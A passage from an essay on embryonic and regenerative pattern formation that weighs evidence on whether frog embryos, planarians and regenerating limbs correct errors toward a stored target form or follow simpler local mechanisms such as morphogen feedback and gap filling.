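To test this, Reversade and De Robertis injected short synthetic strands that stop cells from making a chosen protein. Blocking BMP4 and BMP7 had almost no effect on back halves but made belly halves form nervous tissue, which they normally lack. Blocking ADMP had no effect on belly halves, but in back halves much of the outer layer turned into nervous tissue. When they blocked ADMP, BMP2, BMP4 and BMP7 together in whole embryos, the entire outer layer became nervous tissue. If they left any one of the four unblocked, some skin still formed.

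Reversade and De Robertis then grafted normal tissue into embryos that lacked all four signals. A graft from the belly side restored both skin and nervous tissue, even at the far end of the embryo. A graft of the organizer also restored both, but skin formed only at a distance from the graft, which fits the idea that Chordin restrains ADMP nearby. They acknowledge that they did not directly show ADMP travelling across the embryo.

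In another version, they filled the central cavity of these embryos with BMP4. Although the BMP4 was spread evenly, the pattern returned along the embryo's original back-to-belly axis. The proteins that restrain or release BMP were presumably still in their usual places. This makes the recovery less mysterious, because the embryo did not have to create a new axis.

### How the pattern fits the smaller embryo

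A well-proportioned tadpole needs a shorter BMP gradient as well as a new belly side. Ben-Zvi, Shilo and colleagues proposed in *Scaling of the BMP activation gradient in Xenopus embryos* (2008) that Chordin carries BMPs towards the belly and releases them there, while BMP activity shuts down the production of ADMP. In their model, ADMP builds up only until enough BMP activity reaches the cells that make it. This happens sooner in a small embryo, so the final amount of ADMP depends on the embryo's size.

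Inomata, Shibata and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling of Dorsal-Ventral Patterning by Embryo Size-Dependent Degradation of Spemann's Organizer Signals*, gave the main role to another protein, Sizzled. Belly cells make it where BMP activity is high. It spreads widely and protects Chordin from the enzymes that break it down. Better-protected Chordin reaches farther and limits BMP activity more, which reduces the production of Sizzled. Removing the belly half removes much of the source of Sizzled. Chordin then breaks down faster (a higher k in the simple formula), and its gradient becomes shorter and steeper (a lower λ).

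De Robertis and Colozza (2013), in *Development*, explain the evidence for this. Chordin injected into embryos had a half-life of about 30 minutes, and extra Sizzled prolonged it. Inomata and colleagues found that Chordin did break down faster in embryos halved to remove the belly side. De Robertis and Colozza think the model gives too little weight to ADMP, because back halves without it fail to recover. *Scaling of dorsal-ventral patterning in the Xenopus laevis embryo*, by proponents of the earlier model, treats the two proposals as versions of one mechanism, in which a molecule extends the gradient until the gradient shuts off that molecule's production. They disagree with Inomata and colleagues over whether the molecule is Sizzled or ADMP. The experiments seem compatible with a role for both molecules.

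This circuit can't explain regulation in all animals, because mammalian embryos also regulate and, according to De Robertis and Colozza, mammals have lost the genes for both Sizzled and ADMP. Timoshina and Zaraisky also point to recent work on bird embryos, in which the tension across a sheet of tissue and the contraction of its cells affect each other and help the tissue regulate.

Orlov and colleagues propose that genes they call scalers link a gradient to the size of the embryo. The activity of these genes changes with the embryo's size, and their products adjust the gradient. Some scalers, such as Sizzled, belong to the feedback loop that makes the pattern. Others act on that loop from outside, such as *bp10* in sea urchins and *mmp3* in frogs, which both encode enzymes that affect how long Chordin lasts. Orlov and colleagues found *bp10* more active in half-sized sea urchin embryos,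 as one would expect if a smaller body needs to break down Chordin faster. But *mmp3* was less active in half-sized frog embryos, so its effect must be less direct, perhaps because it also acts through Noggin, another protein that blocks BMPs.

### Normal anatomy by unusual routes

Levin puts more emphasis on cases in which cells recover from an unusual start by taking an unusual path. In 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed the development of the face in frog embryos and measured the resulting tadpoles as they grew. Over the following months, misshapen jaws and gill arches came closer to their normal shapes and relative positions. The displaced parts moved significantly differently from the same parts in normal tadpoles. A fixed programme of movements would have left a misplaced jaw out of place, so the researchers suggested that the structures somehow measure their positions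 relative to nearby organs and adjust.

In 2019, Kaylinnette Pinet, Kelly McLaughlin and colleagues found that tadpoles could reduce several kinds of facial deformity by remodelling their cartilage. They did this before metamorphosis and without needing thyroid hormone, which drives the normal change from tadpole to frog, so the repair is unlikely to be just an early start on metamorphosis. But the finding doesn't show what makes the cartilage start or stop changing. Neighbouring tissues could push and pull a misplaced jaw closer to its usual position even if nothing in the tadpole represents a normal face.

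The correction also has limits. Levin (2023), in *Bioelectric networks*, describes tadpoles with no eyes in their heads and one eye on their tail. The eye can connect to the spinal cord, and the tadpoles can learn a task that requires colour vision. Levin rightly presents this as an impressive adaptation, but the tadpoles do not restore the missing eyes in their heads. So if a tadpole's tissues pursue the goal of a normal face, they don't do so from every starting point.

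In the 1940s, Gerhard Fankhauser studied newts with extra sets of chromosomes. Their cells were larger than usual, but the animals were of roughly normal size because they had fewer cells. In the kidney tubules of a normal larva, several cells form a ring around a central channel. In larvae with five sets of chromosomes, the tubules were about the same size, but fewer cells made up the ring, and sometimes one huge cell curved round to form the whole tube.

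Levin often cites these tubules as the same goal reached by different means. But a morphogen gradient is enough to explain the lower number of cells. It sets borders by distance, so if λ is the same, a region of a given length will contain fewer cells when the cells are larger. The formula that failed for the shortened body therefore works here. It doesn't explain how a single cell bends into a tube, which normally takes several cells attached to one another, and this does look like a different means. The cell may be responding to the tube's diameter, or to something simpler such as fluid pressure or the shape of the surrounding tissue. Finding out would require an experiment that changed one of these and left the others alone.

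### The five tests applied to embryos

Sea urchin embryos can form whole larvae from varied starting points, including single cells and flattened plates of cells. But Hörstadius's cuts and Spemann's belly pieces show that the starting piece must contain, or be able to rebuild, certain sources of signals. Most pieces cut from mosaic embryos do not form whole animals.

The frogs provide better evidence than Driesch had that embryos can reach the same result by different means, as the test requires. Back halves without BMP4 and BMP7 still form normal proportions because ADMP compensates for their loss. This backup has limits, though. Whole embryos without BMP2, BMP4 and BMP7 keep some skin, but their future nervous system is about five times its normal width.

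The frog embryo is a better example of error correction than the strip with two fixed ends. When Reversade and De Robertis injected Chordin into uncut embryos, BMP activity fell and the embryos made more ADMP, as they would if tissue were missing. High BMP activity reduces ADMP production, so the correction fades as BMP activity recovers. This is negative feedback in the full sense, but it regulates BMP activity, and none of these experiments shows that the embryo also compares its proportions with a standard.

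These experiments also haven't changed the target separately from the means of reaching it. Blocking ADMP moderately enlarges the front of the nervous system in whole embryos. If it had only reset the target, back halves without ADMP should have restored the same moderately enlarged nervous system. Instead, nervous tissue took over much of their outer layer, so the treatment had damaged the means of recovery. A better experiment would slightly change how fast Chordin breaks down, wait for new proportions to form, and then cut the embryo to see whether the half restores them. A positive result would not by itself show that cells store a target form.

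The evidence that the goal belongs to the group is mixed. The feedback loop runs between opposite sides of the embryo, so no single cell could complete it. In that sense the group does the correcting, as a whole thermostat does. But this general kind of recovery doesn't require a group. Morgan found that pieces of *Stentor*, a large single-celled organism, also reorganise into small complete *Stentor*. In the frog, moreover, each cell responds to the BMP activity around it, whatever the anatomy of the whole. The belly-piece shows this clearly. Its cells can make nervous tissue, as they do when experimenters block BMP4 and BMP7. But without the organizer, BMP activity stays high, so the cells become belly tissue even though the piece completely fails to form a tadpole.

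## How does a piece of a planarian rebuild the whole worm?

Unlike the belly-piece of an amphibian embryo, a slice from the middle of an adult planarian can replace what it has lost, usually growing back both ends of its body, including the brain, within two weeks. Sánchez Alvarado (2012), in *Q&A*, compares the worm's size to that of a toenail clipping, but its anatomy is complex. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* lists a brain with two lobes, a pair of nerve cords, a branched gut and at least 20 to 30 types of cell. A muscular tube called the pharynx extends through an opening in the worm's belly, and both food and waste pass through it.

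Planarians also use regeneration to reproduce. A worm anchors its tail and pulls until its body tears in two, and both pieces grow into complete worms. Regrowing a head has therefore almost certainly helped planarians leave descendants, though no one can confidently say the same about recovery in halved sea urchin embryos. This benefit is enough to give head regrowth a function on the historical view of purpose, but whether it counts as purposeful on the feedback view depends on how the fragment regrows the head.

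### From the cut to a small worm

Suppose someone cuts off a planarian's head and tail and keeps the trunk. Muscle near each cut contracts, which shrinks the wound, and skin cells at the edge flatten and spread across it, closing it within about 45 minutes. Within six hours, neoblasts throughout the fragment are dividing faster, as they do after any injury. If tissue is missing, neoblasts also move towards the wound by about 18 hours, and two to three days after the cut they go through a second burst of division there, which builds the blastema.

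The blastema supplies the new head and tail, but the trunk between them is still sized for a larger worm. Some of its cells die near the wound within four hours, and a second wave of cell death, throughout the body, peaks at about three days. Durant, Lobo and colleagues (2016), in *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration*, describe this second wave as a likely means of fitting the old organs to the smaller body. Over the next week or two, the old and new tissues remodel together into a small worm with normal proportions. A tail fragment has no pharynx, so it can't eat until it has made one from material it already contains.

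### The smallest piece that works

In 1898, Morgan, who also experimented on half frog embryos, looked for the smallest piece of a planarian that could regrow a whole worm. According to Sánchez Alvarado, Morgan measured a worm under a microscope, cut an enlarged outline of it from cardboard, and then cut out and weighed the part of the outline that matched each fragment. The whole outline weighed 279.5 milligrams, and the part matching the smallest fragment that became a complete worm weighed 1 milligram. Biologists still quote the resulting figure of 1/279. It is a ratio of areas, and it does not mean that every larger fragment will regenerate.

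Later writers count cells instead. *The “Stars and Stripes” Metaphor for Animal Regeneration* gives about 10,000 cells for a tiny planarian fragment that can still regenerate, and 100 to 300 for a colonial sea squirt. *Put a tiger in your tank* cites only 1,500 for some flatworms.

A very small piece of a large worm may fail to regenerate because it is mostly wound. Holmes (1911), in *Minimal size reduction in planarians through successive regenerations*, therefore approached the size limit more gradually. Holmes cut a worm into fifteen or twenty pieces, let them regenerate into small worms, cut those up in turn, and repeated this until the pieces no longer regenerated completely. Near the limit, regeneration became very slow, and many pieces lived for months without restoring their missing parts. The results don't show whether these pieces had too few neoblasts or too little room for all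 the regions of a worm.

Whether a piece can regenerate depends on where it comes from as well as its size. Morgan found that the pharynx and the tip of the head, in front of the eyes, cannot regenerate a worm. The biologist Phil Newmark explains in the Node's *Forgotten classics- T. H. Morgan and planarian regeneration* (2016) that these regions have no stem cells.

### One cell in a dying host

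Wagner, Wang and Reddien (2011) asked whether a single neoblast can supply every tissue or whether different neoblasts supply different tissues. They irradiated worms with a dose that killed most of the dividing cells. Within a week, some of the scattered survivors had grown into colonies. Each colony descended from one cell but contained nerve cells, gut cells and other types.

They then transplanted single neoblasts of this kind into worms' tails after radiation had destroyed the worms' own neoblasts. *An entire flatworm regenerated from a single adult cell* (Yong, 2011) describes how the host died from the head backwards while the donor cell's descendants spread forwards from the tail. The worm became a stunted lump with no recognisable head before it regenerated, and its whole body came to match the donor cell genetically. When the researchers cut the new worm in half, both halves regenerated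 too. The rescue doesn't work every time, partly because not all neoblasts are alike. *Prospectively Isolated Tetraspanin+ Neoblasts Are Adult Pluripotent Stem Cells Underlying Planaria Regeneration* later distinguished 12 subtypes and reported that single cells from one of them could rescue irradiated worms.

These transplants show that one adult cell can give rise to all the cells in a worm. They show much less about where the worm's shape comes from, because the donor cell's descendants always had host tissue next to them and could have copied its layout piece by piece as they replaced it. Neuhof, Levin and Rechavi point out in *Vertically- and horizontally-transmitted memories* (2016) that nobody had grown a worm from a neoblast without a mature body around it. They think it unclear whether neoblasts contain the information about where to put new tissue and when to stop. According to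 The Scientist, separated neoblasts rarely even divide in a dish.

Durant and colleagues propose a thought experiment with two planarian species. *Schmidtea mediterranea*, the species most laboratories use, has a rounded head, and *Polycelis felina* has a pointed one. Suppose someone killed half the neoblasts in a round-headed worm, replaced them with neoblasts from a pointed-headed one, and cut off the head after the two kinds had mixed. Durant and colleagues say no existing model predicts the shape of the new head, or even whether growth would ever stop.

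### Choosing between a head and a tail

Cells on either side of a cut were neighbours before it and had almost the same positional information. But those on the front piece have to make a tail, while those on the back piece have to make a head. Durant and colleagues, like Neuhof and colleagues, conclude that cells at a wound need information from the rest of their fragment.

This choice depends on Wnts, a family of signalling proteins that act on cells through another protein, β-catenin. β-catenin activity in a planarian is high at the tail and falls towards the head. Researchers can reduce it by RNA interference, in which they give the worm double-stranded RNA that silences a matching gene. If they silence β-catenin and then cut the worm, a head grows where the tail should be. Uncut worms given the same treatment also grow heads around their edges as new cells replace old ones.

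In a normal worm, any wound switches on a gene called *wnt1*, but only forward-facing wounds strongly switch on *notum*. The *notum* gene encodes an enzyme that disables Wnt proteins by removing a chemical group they need to bind to their receptors. Wnt activity therefore stays high at a backward-facing wound, which grows a tail, and drops at a forward-facing wound, which grows a head. Both genes become active within about six hours of the injury, long before a blastema is visible.

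This leaves the question of how *notum* switches on only at forward-facing wounds. In *egal-1 and microtubules promote regeneration polarity in planarians*, Miliard, Moreno and colleagues (2025) studied the muscle fibres that run lengthwise along the worm, where wounds switch on *notum*. They found that injury also switches on *egal-1* in these fibres. This gene resembles a fruit fly gene involved in moving RNA to one side of a cell, which cells do along protein rods called microtubules. When Miliard and colleagues silenced *egal-1* or broke up the microtubules with drugs, backward-facing wounds switched on *notum* as well. They still describe the core mechanism as unresolved.

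If this is right, the neighbouring cells at the cut were in different situations, because a lengthwise muscle fibre in one piece has lost whatever lay in front of it, while a fibre in the other piece has lost whatever lay behind. If muscle cells have a built-in front and back, each could respond correctly without signals from the rest of the fragment. Signals from farther away may also matter. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* describes trunk fragments that grow a head at each end after treatment with octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. But octanol acts on the whole fragment, so this doesn't show how far the signals normally travel.

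Low Wnt activity is not enough to make a head. In *The planarian dorsal–ventral boundary regulates anterior–posterior axis growth and patterning*, Maybrun, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) noticed that when β-catenin is low, extra heads appear almost only along the worm's rim, where its back meets its belly. They grafted tissue upside down into worms, which produced goblet-shaped outgrowths with their own rims. When they then silenced β-catenin, these outgrowths became head-like and grew eyes in the middle of the worm's back. When they removed the rim instead, neither low Wnt activity nor a forward-facing wound switched on the usual genes for the front of the body.

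So a head can form wherever rim tissue has low Wnt activity, even on a worm that already has a head. This is some evidence against the idea that the worm compares itself with a plan that includes exactly one head. But silencing β-catenin might also disable whatever would normally make that comparison.

### The map in the muscle

A new head also needs the right organs in the right places. Planarian muscle cells express different genes, called position control genes, in different regions of the body. This pattern of expression acts as a map for the neoblasts and their descendants. If a tail fragment kept only the tail's part of the map, it would have no instructions for making a head.

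The map changes within 30 to 48 hours of the cut. A tail fragment switches on head genes at its front end, and the regions where tail genes are active shrink towards the back. Much of this happens in muscle cells that were there before the injury, and it doesn't always require new tissue. Reviewing earlier work in *Positional information specifies the site of organ regeneration and not tissue maintenance*, Hill and Petersen (2018) note that the activity of some position control genes still shifts in head fragments without stem cells. The map can therefore show a complete worm while most of the organs are still missing.

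The map also has to fit a fragment of any length. A gradient with a fixed λ couldn't do this, as the shortened embryo showed. Stückemann, Cleland and colleagues (2017), in *Antagonistic Self-Organizing Patterning Systems Control Maintenance and Regeneration of the Anteroposterior Axis*, found that the Wnt gradient in the tail regulates itself through feedback, and that the head and tail systems inhibit each other. This would help explain how the two ends divide the space between them. Timoshina and Zaraisky suspect that regenerating animals combine several ways of scaling, including growth and mechanical constraints. They consider the details in planarians less settled than the worms' textbook status might suggest.

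### Worms with extra eyes

In every regenerating fragment, the muscle map temporarily does not match the anatomy. As a severed head regrows into a whole worm, the part of the map that belongs to the head shrinks towards the tip, but the eyes are still in their old position. Researchers at the Whitehead Institute used this mismatch to find out whether new eye cells go to the position the map specifies or to the existing eyes.

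Some neoblasts across a wide region, from the head back towards the pharynx, switch on eye genes. Their descendants stop dividing, migrate to where the eyes form, and mature when they arrive. *map3k1 is required for spatial restriction of progenitor differentiation in planarians* (2026) reports that after researchers silenced the gene *map3k1*, eye cells matured too early, along the route, and left scattered eyes, while other cells matured inside the wrong organs. Eventually the worms developed teratomas, which are growths of jumbled tissue. Evidently the worm needs both a correct map and migrating cells that mature only when they reach the right place on it.

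MIT News' *A blueprint for regeneration* describes the main experiment. The researchers cut off a worm's head, waited three days and removed one eye from the head piece. The new eye formed closer to the tip than the remaining eye. If they removed the eye on the same day as the head, the new one formed level with the other. Presumably the new eye in that case had started to form before the map moved, and kept attracting cells to the old position.

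They could also make worms grow extra eyes. When they cut away the side of the body as well as the head, migrating cells sometimes ended up too far from the existing eyes to join them and began a third eye instead. The same surgery on a three-eyed worm produced a worm with five. The extra eyes lasted, connected to the brain and responded to light. Deniz Atabay, LoCascio and colleagues (2018) explain these results in *Self-organization and progenitor targeting generate stable patterns in planarian regeneration* with three properties: future eye cells arise over a broad zone, cues from the map draw them towards a target, and an eye that already exists or has begun to form takes in those that come near.

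A little arithmetic shows why an extra eye can last. Suppose that s new cells reach an eye each day and that a fraction d of its cells die each day. The number of cells N then changes at the rate

dN/dt = s − dN

and settles at s/d. With 5 arrivals a day and a daily loss of 5 per cent, the eye settles at 100 cells. If someone removes it and a new one starts at the same site, it has about 50 cells after two weeks and keeps approaching 100. This is like the heater that gives out a constant 2,000 watts. It brings the eye back to its usual size without measuring anything. Now suppose that two eyes on one side share the same supply equally. Each settles at 50 cells, and nothing in the equation favours going back to one eye.

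Hill and Petersen found something close to this. They made four-eyed worms by silencing *notum*, which moved the site where new eyes form forwards while the original pair stayed in place. When they labelled newly made cells, they found that each eye received fewer of them than an eye in a normal worm, but the total per worm was about the same. Both pairs lasted for the full 200 days of the experiment, more than three times as long as a planarian takes to replace all the cells in an eye. Both pairs disappeared when Hill and Petersen blocked the production of new eye cells, so the original eyes also needed new cells to survive. Yet when they cut out one of the original eyes, it failed to grow back in 37 of 38 cases.

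Durant and colleagues write that each worm has a specific target morphology. If that target includes two eyes, a third eye is an error. The worm constantly replaces dying cells, which gives it the means to correct the error, but it keeps sending new cells to the extra eye. Surgery alone produced these worms, so a silenced gene cannot have disabled their ability to correct the error.

Hill and Petersen's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the surgery rewrote the worm's target, which is what Levin argues happened in worms that keep regenerating two heads after further cuts. If the new target had been four eyes in those four places, the missing eye should have grown back. Hill and Petersen had silenced a gene in their worms, but they report that cut worms rescaling normally can also maintain an eye in a place where they would not regrow it.

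The target may also be too coarse to include the number of eyes, specifying only something like a head at one end and a tail at the other. In that case, the claim is much weaker than it sounds, and its proponents need to say in advance which features the target includes. For eyes, the simplest reading is that the map determines where new ones start and that the worm maintains whatever eyes it has.

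### Replacing what is missing

The pharynx behaves differently from the eye. Bohr, Shiroor and Adler (2021), in *Planarian stem cells sense the identity of the missing pharynx*, removed it with a brief dose of sodium azide, which leaves other tissues unharmed. Three days later, the worms had more neoblasts of the type that makes a pharynx. Removing 50 to 80 per cent of the pharynx also had this effect, but cutting into it without removing any, removing tissue from the worm's flank beside it, or cutting off the head did not. Cutting off the head increased the neoblasts that make eyes, muscle and nerves, which were unchanged after the loss of the pharynx.

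Earlier work had suggested that neoblasts respond to the size and position of a wound, regardless of what is missing. Bohr and colleagues also found some support for this. Cells they labelled immediately after an amputation turned up in the pharynx whether the worm had lost its pharynx or its head, but cells labelled a day later did so only if the worm had lost its pharynx. The response to injury seems to be general at first and then more selective.

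This is the clearest sign in planarians of a response to the loss of a particular part, though the mechanism could be simple. A mature pharynx might release a substance that restrains the neoblasts that would make another one. Losing the pharynx would remove that restraint until the worm regrew it. This would be negative feedback on the amount of pharynx, and it would not require any representation of the whole worm. The extra division of these neoblasts peaked within two days and was back to normal by the fifth. That timing fits a response that fades as the pharynx grows back, but it would also fit a burst that always lasts about five days.

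Eyes don't need such a response. Bohr and colleagues found that a worm could replace an eye without neoblast division if it had lost only the eye. The ordinary supply of migrating cells seems to be enough, as in the arithmetic above. Within one animal, then, one organ may regrow because the body detects and responds to its loss, while another may regrow from a supply of cells that continues whether or not the organ is missing.

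### How planarians do on the five tests

Planarians reach the same end state from varied starts better than any embryo discussed so far. Even starving worms keep their form as they shrink, and Holmes cites a study in which they shrank to between a tenth and a twelfth of their original size. But their proportions vary slightly with size. *Allometry of cell types in planarians by single-cell transcriptomics* (Emili, Pérez-Posada and colleagues, 2025) found that large and small worms have the same types of cell in different ratios. One type of gut cell varied most, perhaps because it stores energy. An experimenter who specifies the end state beforehand must therefore specify it for a worm of a given size. The lopsided and five-eyed worms also show that some details of the end state depend on the position and timing of the cuts.

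There is less evidence that planarians can regenerate the same parts by different means. In one experiment, Sánchez Alvarado's group irradiated a worm's head and tail while a lead shield protected the trunk. The neoblasts in the trunk stayed there as long as the worm was uninjured, but after the researchers cut off its head, they moved into the irradiated tissue towards the wound. So distant neoblasts can move towards a wound when the local ones are dead. The pharynx has fewer alternative ways to regenerate. Bohr and colleagues could prevent its regeneration by blocking neoblast division, or a signalling protein called ERK, at the right time.

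The pharynx is the best evidence that regeneration depends on error, because the response there depends on the loss of that organ. The evidence still lacks a false signal, such as a treatment that triggers the same response in a worm with an intact pharynx. The growth of a head rather than a tail is weaker evidence. The activation of *notum* depends on the direction a wound faces, and none of the experiments on it shows that it also depends on whether the worm lacks a head.

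Some parts of the worm do have a target that researchers can change without changing the machinery that builds the part. Hill and Petersen removed 40 of the new front eyes from their four-eyed worms, and all 40 grew back in the new position. The machinery for making eyes was the same as before, and only the map had changed. This goes further than the frog experiments, in which blocking ADMP damaged the recovery itself. But the target is only for the position of one organ, and the strip with two fixed ends had something similar.

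Brain size is probably the strongest candidate for a goal that belongs to the group of cells. *Size matters* describes a study in which worms kept a specific ratio of brain neurons to body size while growing, shrinking and regenerating. This ratio is a property of the whole worm, not of any single neuron. The study links it to a Wnt gene active at the back of the brain and to *notum* at the front, and these two opposing signals might hold the ratio steady much as the fixed ends of the strip did. One test would be to graft extra brain tissue into an uninjured worm and see whether the surplus disappears, though the extra eyes are a reason not to assume that it would.

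## How do regenerating tissues know when to stop?

A planarian fragment grows new tissue while it breaks down old tissue, so it is hard to say exactly when it has finished regenerating. The end point is easier to see in a salamander, which regrows a hand if it loses a hand and a whole arm if it loses the arm. In either case, as Fields and Levin put it, the cells stop "when the correct limb is completed". They describe this as a test-operate-exit loop, in which the cells test whether the limb is right, grow if it isn't, and stop once it is.

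A regenerating limb stops growing at about the time it is complete, but researchers disagree about whether it stops because it is complete. At least four mechanisms could end growth at the right point, and they differ in what, if anything, the tissue has to measure.

| Mechanism | What the tissue measures | When growth stops |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a stored whole | The difference between the present anatomy and a record of the earlier one | The two match |
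| Gap filling | The difference between neighbouring cells' positions | No neighbours are more than one step apart |
| Feedback from total mass or function | How much of the organ the body has, or how much work the organ does | The total reaches a set value |
| A programme that runs out | Nothing, once growth has begun | The cells or signals that drive growth are used up |

All four can produce a normal limb after an ordinary amputation. The informative experiments are unusual ones, in which a leg starts out too long, a mouse has several spleens, or a mutant fish's fins keep growing.

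### A whole stored in pieces

Bessonov, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory*, modeled how tissue might compare itself with a stored whole. In their computer model, every cell sends out a signal that weakens with distance and stores the total signal it receives from the other cells. Removing part of the tissue reduces the signal the remaining cells receive, and this shortfall stimulates growth until the new total matches the stored one.

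Suppose three cells, A, B and C, are in a row, spaced 1 apart, and each emits a signal that falls off as 1/d² with distance d. A receives 1 from B and 0.25 from C, for a total of 1.25. B receives 1 from each side, for a total of 2. Without C, both totals drop to 1, so A is short by 0.25 and B by 1. A new cell in C's old place restores both totals. A new cell on the far side of A would instead bring A's total to 2, more than the 1.25 it remembers, which the model does not allow.

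In simulations, this procedure regrew missing parts of rectangles, ellipses and letters of the alphabet, though it went wrong if the missing part was too large. Each cell in the model remembers only a single number, but that number depends on where all the other cells are, so the totals return to normal only when the overall shape does. A tissue that worked like this would be detecting an error in the whole, and the goal would very clearly belong to the group. Bessonov and colleagues say it is not yet known whether such memory operates in regenerating tissue, so the model only shows that the mechanism is possible.

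### Filling gaps in a cockroach leg

The clearest evidence about what growing tissue measures comes from insects. In the 1960s and 1970s, the German zoologist Horst Bohn cut the legs of young cockroaches and rejoined them with pieces missing or repeated. Insects replace their outer covering when they moult, so the result of a graft appears one or two moults later.

If we number the levels of one leg segment from 1, nearest the body, to 10, each number stands for a positional value, a lasting property of a cell that reflects where along the segment it came from. Bohn's results fit the rule that when neighbouring cells have values more than one step apart, new cells grow between them and take on the values in between.

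Suppose someone removes the middle of the segment and joins levels 1–3 to levels 8–10. The gap between 3 and 8 fills with 4, 5, 6 and 7:

1 2 3 **4 5 6 7** 8 9 10

The segment is back to its normal length and looks as if the leg had noticed what was missing. Now join levels 1–8 of one leg to levels 3–10 of another. This segment has sixteen levels, six too many, but at the join an 8 sits next to a 3. The same rule fills that gap too:

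1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 **7 6 5 4** 3 4 5 6 7 8 9 10

The result has twenty levels, four of them in reverse order. In general, if the stump ends at level a and the graft begins at a different level b, the rule adds |a − b| − 1 levels. The final length is 10 if b is greater than a, and 10 + 2(a − b) if b is smaller.

Bohn found both outcomes. The Max Planck Institute for Biology's *Pattern formation within a segment* describes one of the long grafts on a scale of nine levels. A stump with levels 1 to 8 received a piece with levels 4 to 9, and the leg ended up with seventeen levels. The spines on the tissue that grew between the stump and the graft pointed backwards, as one would expect if its levels run in reverse.

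The long leg is hard to explain with most of the alternatives. In the ten-level example, a segment that is already six levels too long grows until it is ten too long. Feedback from total size would have prevented this. The segment would not have grown under Bessonov and colleagues' model either, because every cell in the sixteen-level segment has more cells around it than before and would receive more signal than its remembered level. The leg also doesn't behave like the strip with two fixed ends. The Max Planck Institute for Biology argues that a gradient running from a source at one end of the segment to a sink at the other should have restored the normal order of levels.

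*Cell division during intercalary regeneration in the cockroach leg* describes control grafts that test whether any wound sets off a burst of growth. These grafts joined cells from the same level of the leg. Cells near the wounds divided enough to replace those that had moved to close the gap in the skin, but no new structures formed. In grafts that joined cells from different levels, cells also divided at the join itself.

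The reverse also happens, and nothing grows even though a lot is missing. The numbering starts again in each segment of the leg, so level 2 of the thigh matches level 2 of the shin. Bart (1988), in *Proximodistal leg regeneration in Carausius morosus*, cut the thigh and the shin of stick insects about a fifth of the way along each, and attached the lower part of the shin to the stump of the thigh. The leg now lacked its knee and most of its thigh, but in most cases the join healed well and nothing grew there. This fits the gap-filling rule, because the levels on either side of the join matched, whereas a comparison with a whole leg would have shown a very large error.

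Real legs don't follow the rule exactly. Bart found that the inserted pieces in stick insects were much shorter than the missing part. In cockroaches, most of the new tissue comes from the side of the join that originally lay farther from the body, so those cells have to take on values that belong closer to the body than their own. Bart suggests that they do so because they grow faster than the cells on the other side, and so are the first to reach a stage at which their values can change.

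It isn't certain how cells detect a gap. The Max Planck Institute for Biology describes a model in which neighbouring types of cell maintain each other. In fruit fly embryos, for instance, cells with an active *engrailed* gene release a signal that maintains the neighbouring type, which releases a signal that keeps *engrailed* active. A cell next to the wrong neighbour would lose the signal that maintains it. But not every cell can need both its normal neighbours, because in the twenty-level leg the first 8 has a 7 on each side and never touches a 9.

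In *Positional information revisited*, Wolpert (1989) still considered grafts like these the best evidence that cells have positional values at all, and that growth smooths out differences between them. The grafts also show error correction, because a mismatch triggers growth that reduces it. An experimenter can trigger this growth with a false signal by creating a mismatch in a leg that lacks nothing. The planarian experiments had no such false signal. But the error is a difference between adjacent cells, and correcting it restores the leg only if the pieces are in the right order. In nature they nearly always are, since losing the middle of a leg leaves a low positional value next to a high one. The reverse order, such as an 8 joined to a 3, is likely to occur only through surgery.

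### Why misaligned grafts grow extra limbs

In 1976, Vernon French, Peter Bryant and Susan Bryant extended the gap-filling rule from the length of a limb to its circumference to explain results from cockroach legs, salamander limbs and the patches of tissue in fruit fly larvae that become legs and wings. In their model, each cell has a second positional value for its place around the limb, numbered like the hours on a clock. Gaps fill by the shorter way round, so the cells that fill a gap between 2 and 5 become 3 and 4. They also proposed that the end of a limb grows out wherever there is a complete circle of values, as there is on an ordinary stump.

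If an experimenter attaches the lower part of a right leg to the stump of a left leg, keeping the upper and lower surfaces aligned, the two clock faces run in opposite directions. The 12s meet at the top and the 6s at the bottom, but the stump's 3 meets the graft's 9 on one side, and its 9 meets the graft's 3 on the other. Just above the point where 3 meets 9, 2 meets 10, and the shorter way round is through 1, 12 and 11. Just below it, 4 meets 8, and the shorter way is through 5, 6 and 7. Together, the old and new cells around that point form a complete circle. The same happens on the opposite side, so the model predicts two extra legs.

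Truby (1986), in *The growth of supernumerary legs in the cockroach*, exchanged left and right legs halfway down the shin, and a pair of extra legs grew at the join. *The relationship between growth and pattern formation* describes extra limbs in salamanders after the same kind of exchange, and after experimenters rotated a blastema 180 degrees on its stump.

These animals had a stump with a new end already attached, so no limb was missing. If their cells had been comparing the limb with a stored plan, they should not have grown two more legs. The gap-filling model predicts how many extra legs will grow and where. The extra legs could still be compatible with a stored plan if the graft disrupted the comparison, as a lamp next to the sensor disrupts a thermostat, but a stored plan doesn't predict their number or position without further assumptions about that disruption.

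### Addresses in a salamander's arm

For a long time, biologists inferred positional values from grafts, as numbers, and knew of no molecules that corresponded to them. Recent work on the axolotl, a Mexican salamander, has identified some. After an amputation, cells on the thumb side of the stump release a signalling protein called Fgf8, while cells on the little-finger side release another, called Shh. Each signal helps to sustain the other, and together they drive the limb's growth. Neither is present in an uninjured limb, so the cells must store which side they are on in some other way.

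In *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025) found about 300 genes whose activity differs between the thumb and little-finger sides of the limb. The clearest difference was in *Hand2*, which stays slightly active on the little-finger side throughout life. After an amputation, its activity rises about sixfold and enables some of the cells to make Shh, which further boosts *Hand2*. When regeneration ends, the cells stop making Shh, but *Hand2* stays active at its original low level and can trigger Shh again after another injury.

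Researchers can change this memory in thumb-side cells. Otsuki and colleagues moved thumb-side cells to the little-finger side, where they kept their identity while the limb was intact. When the researchers amputated the limb, the transplanted cells that joined the blastema switched on *Hand2*, and after a second amputation some of them made Shh. A brief dose of a drug that activates the Shh pathway also gave thumb-side cells in a blastema lasting *Hand2* activity, but it did not change cells in the same animal's uninjured limb. Little-finger cells moved to the thumb side kept their identity, and the limbs regenerated abnormally.

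The salamander has a stored value that an experimenter can change with a brief intervention and that persists through regeneration. No one has shown as much for the frog embryo. But each salamander cell stores something like an address and keeps it when transplanted, so these results can be explained without a record of the whole arm.

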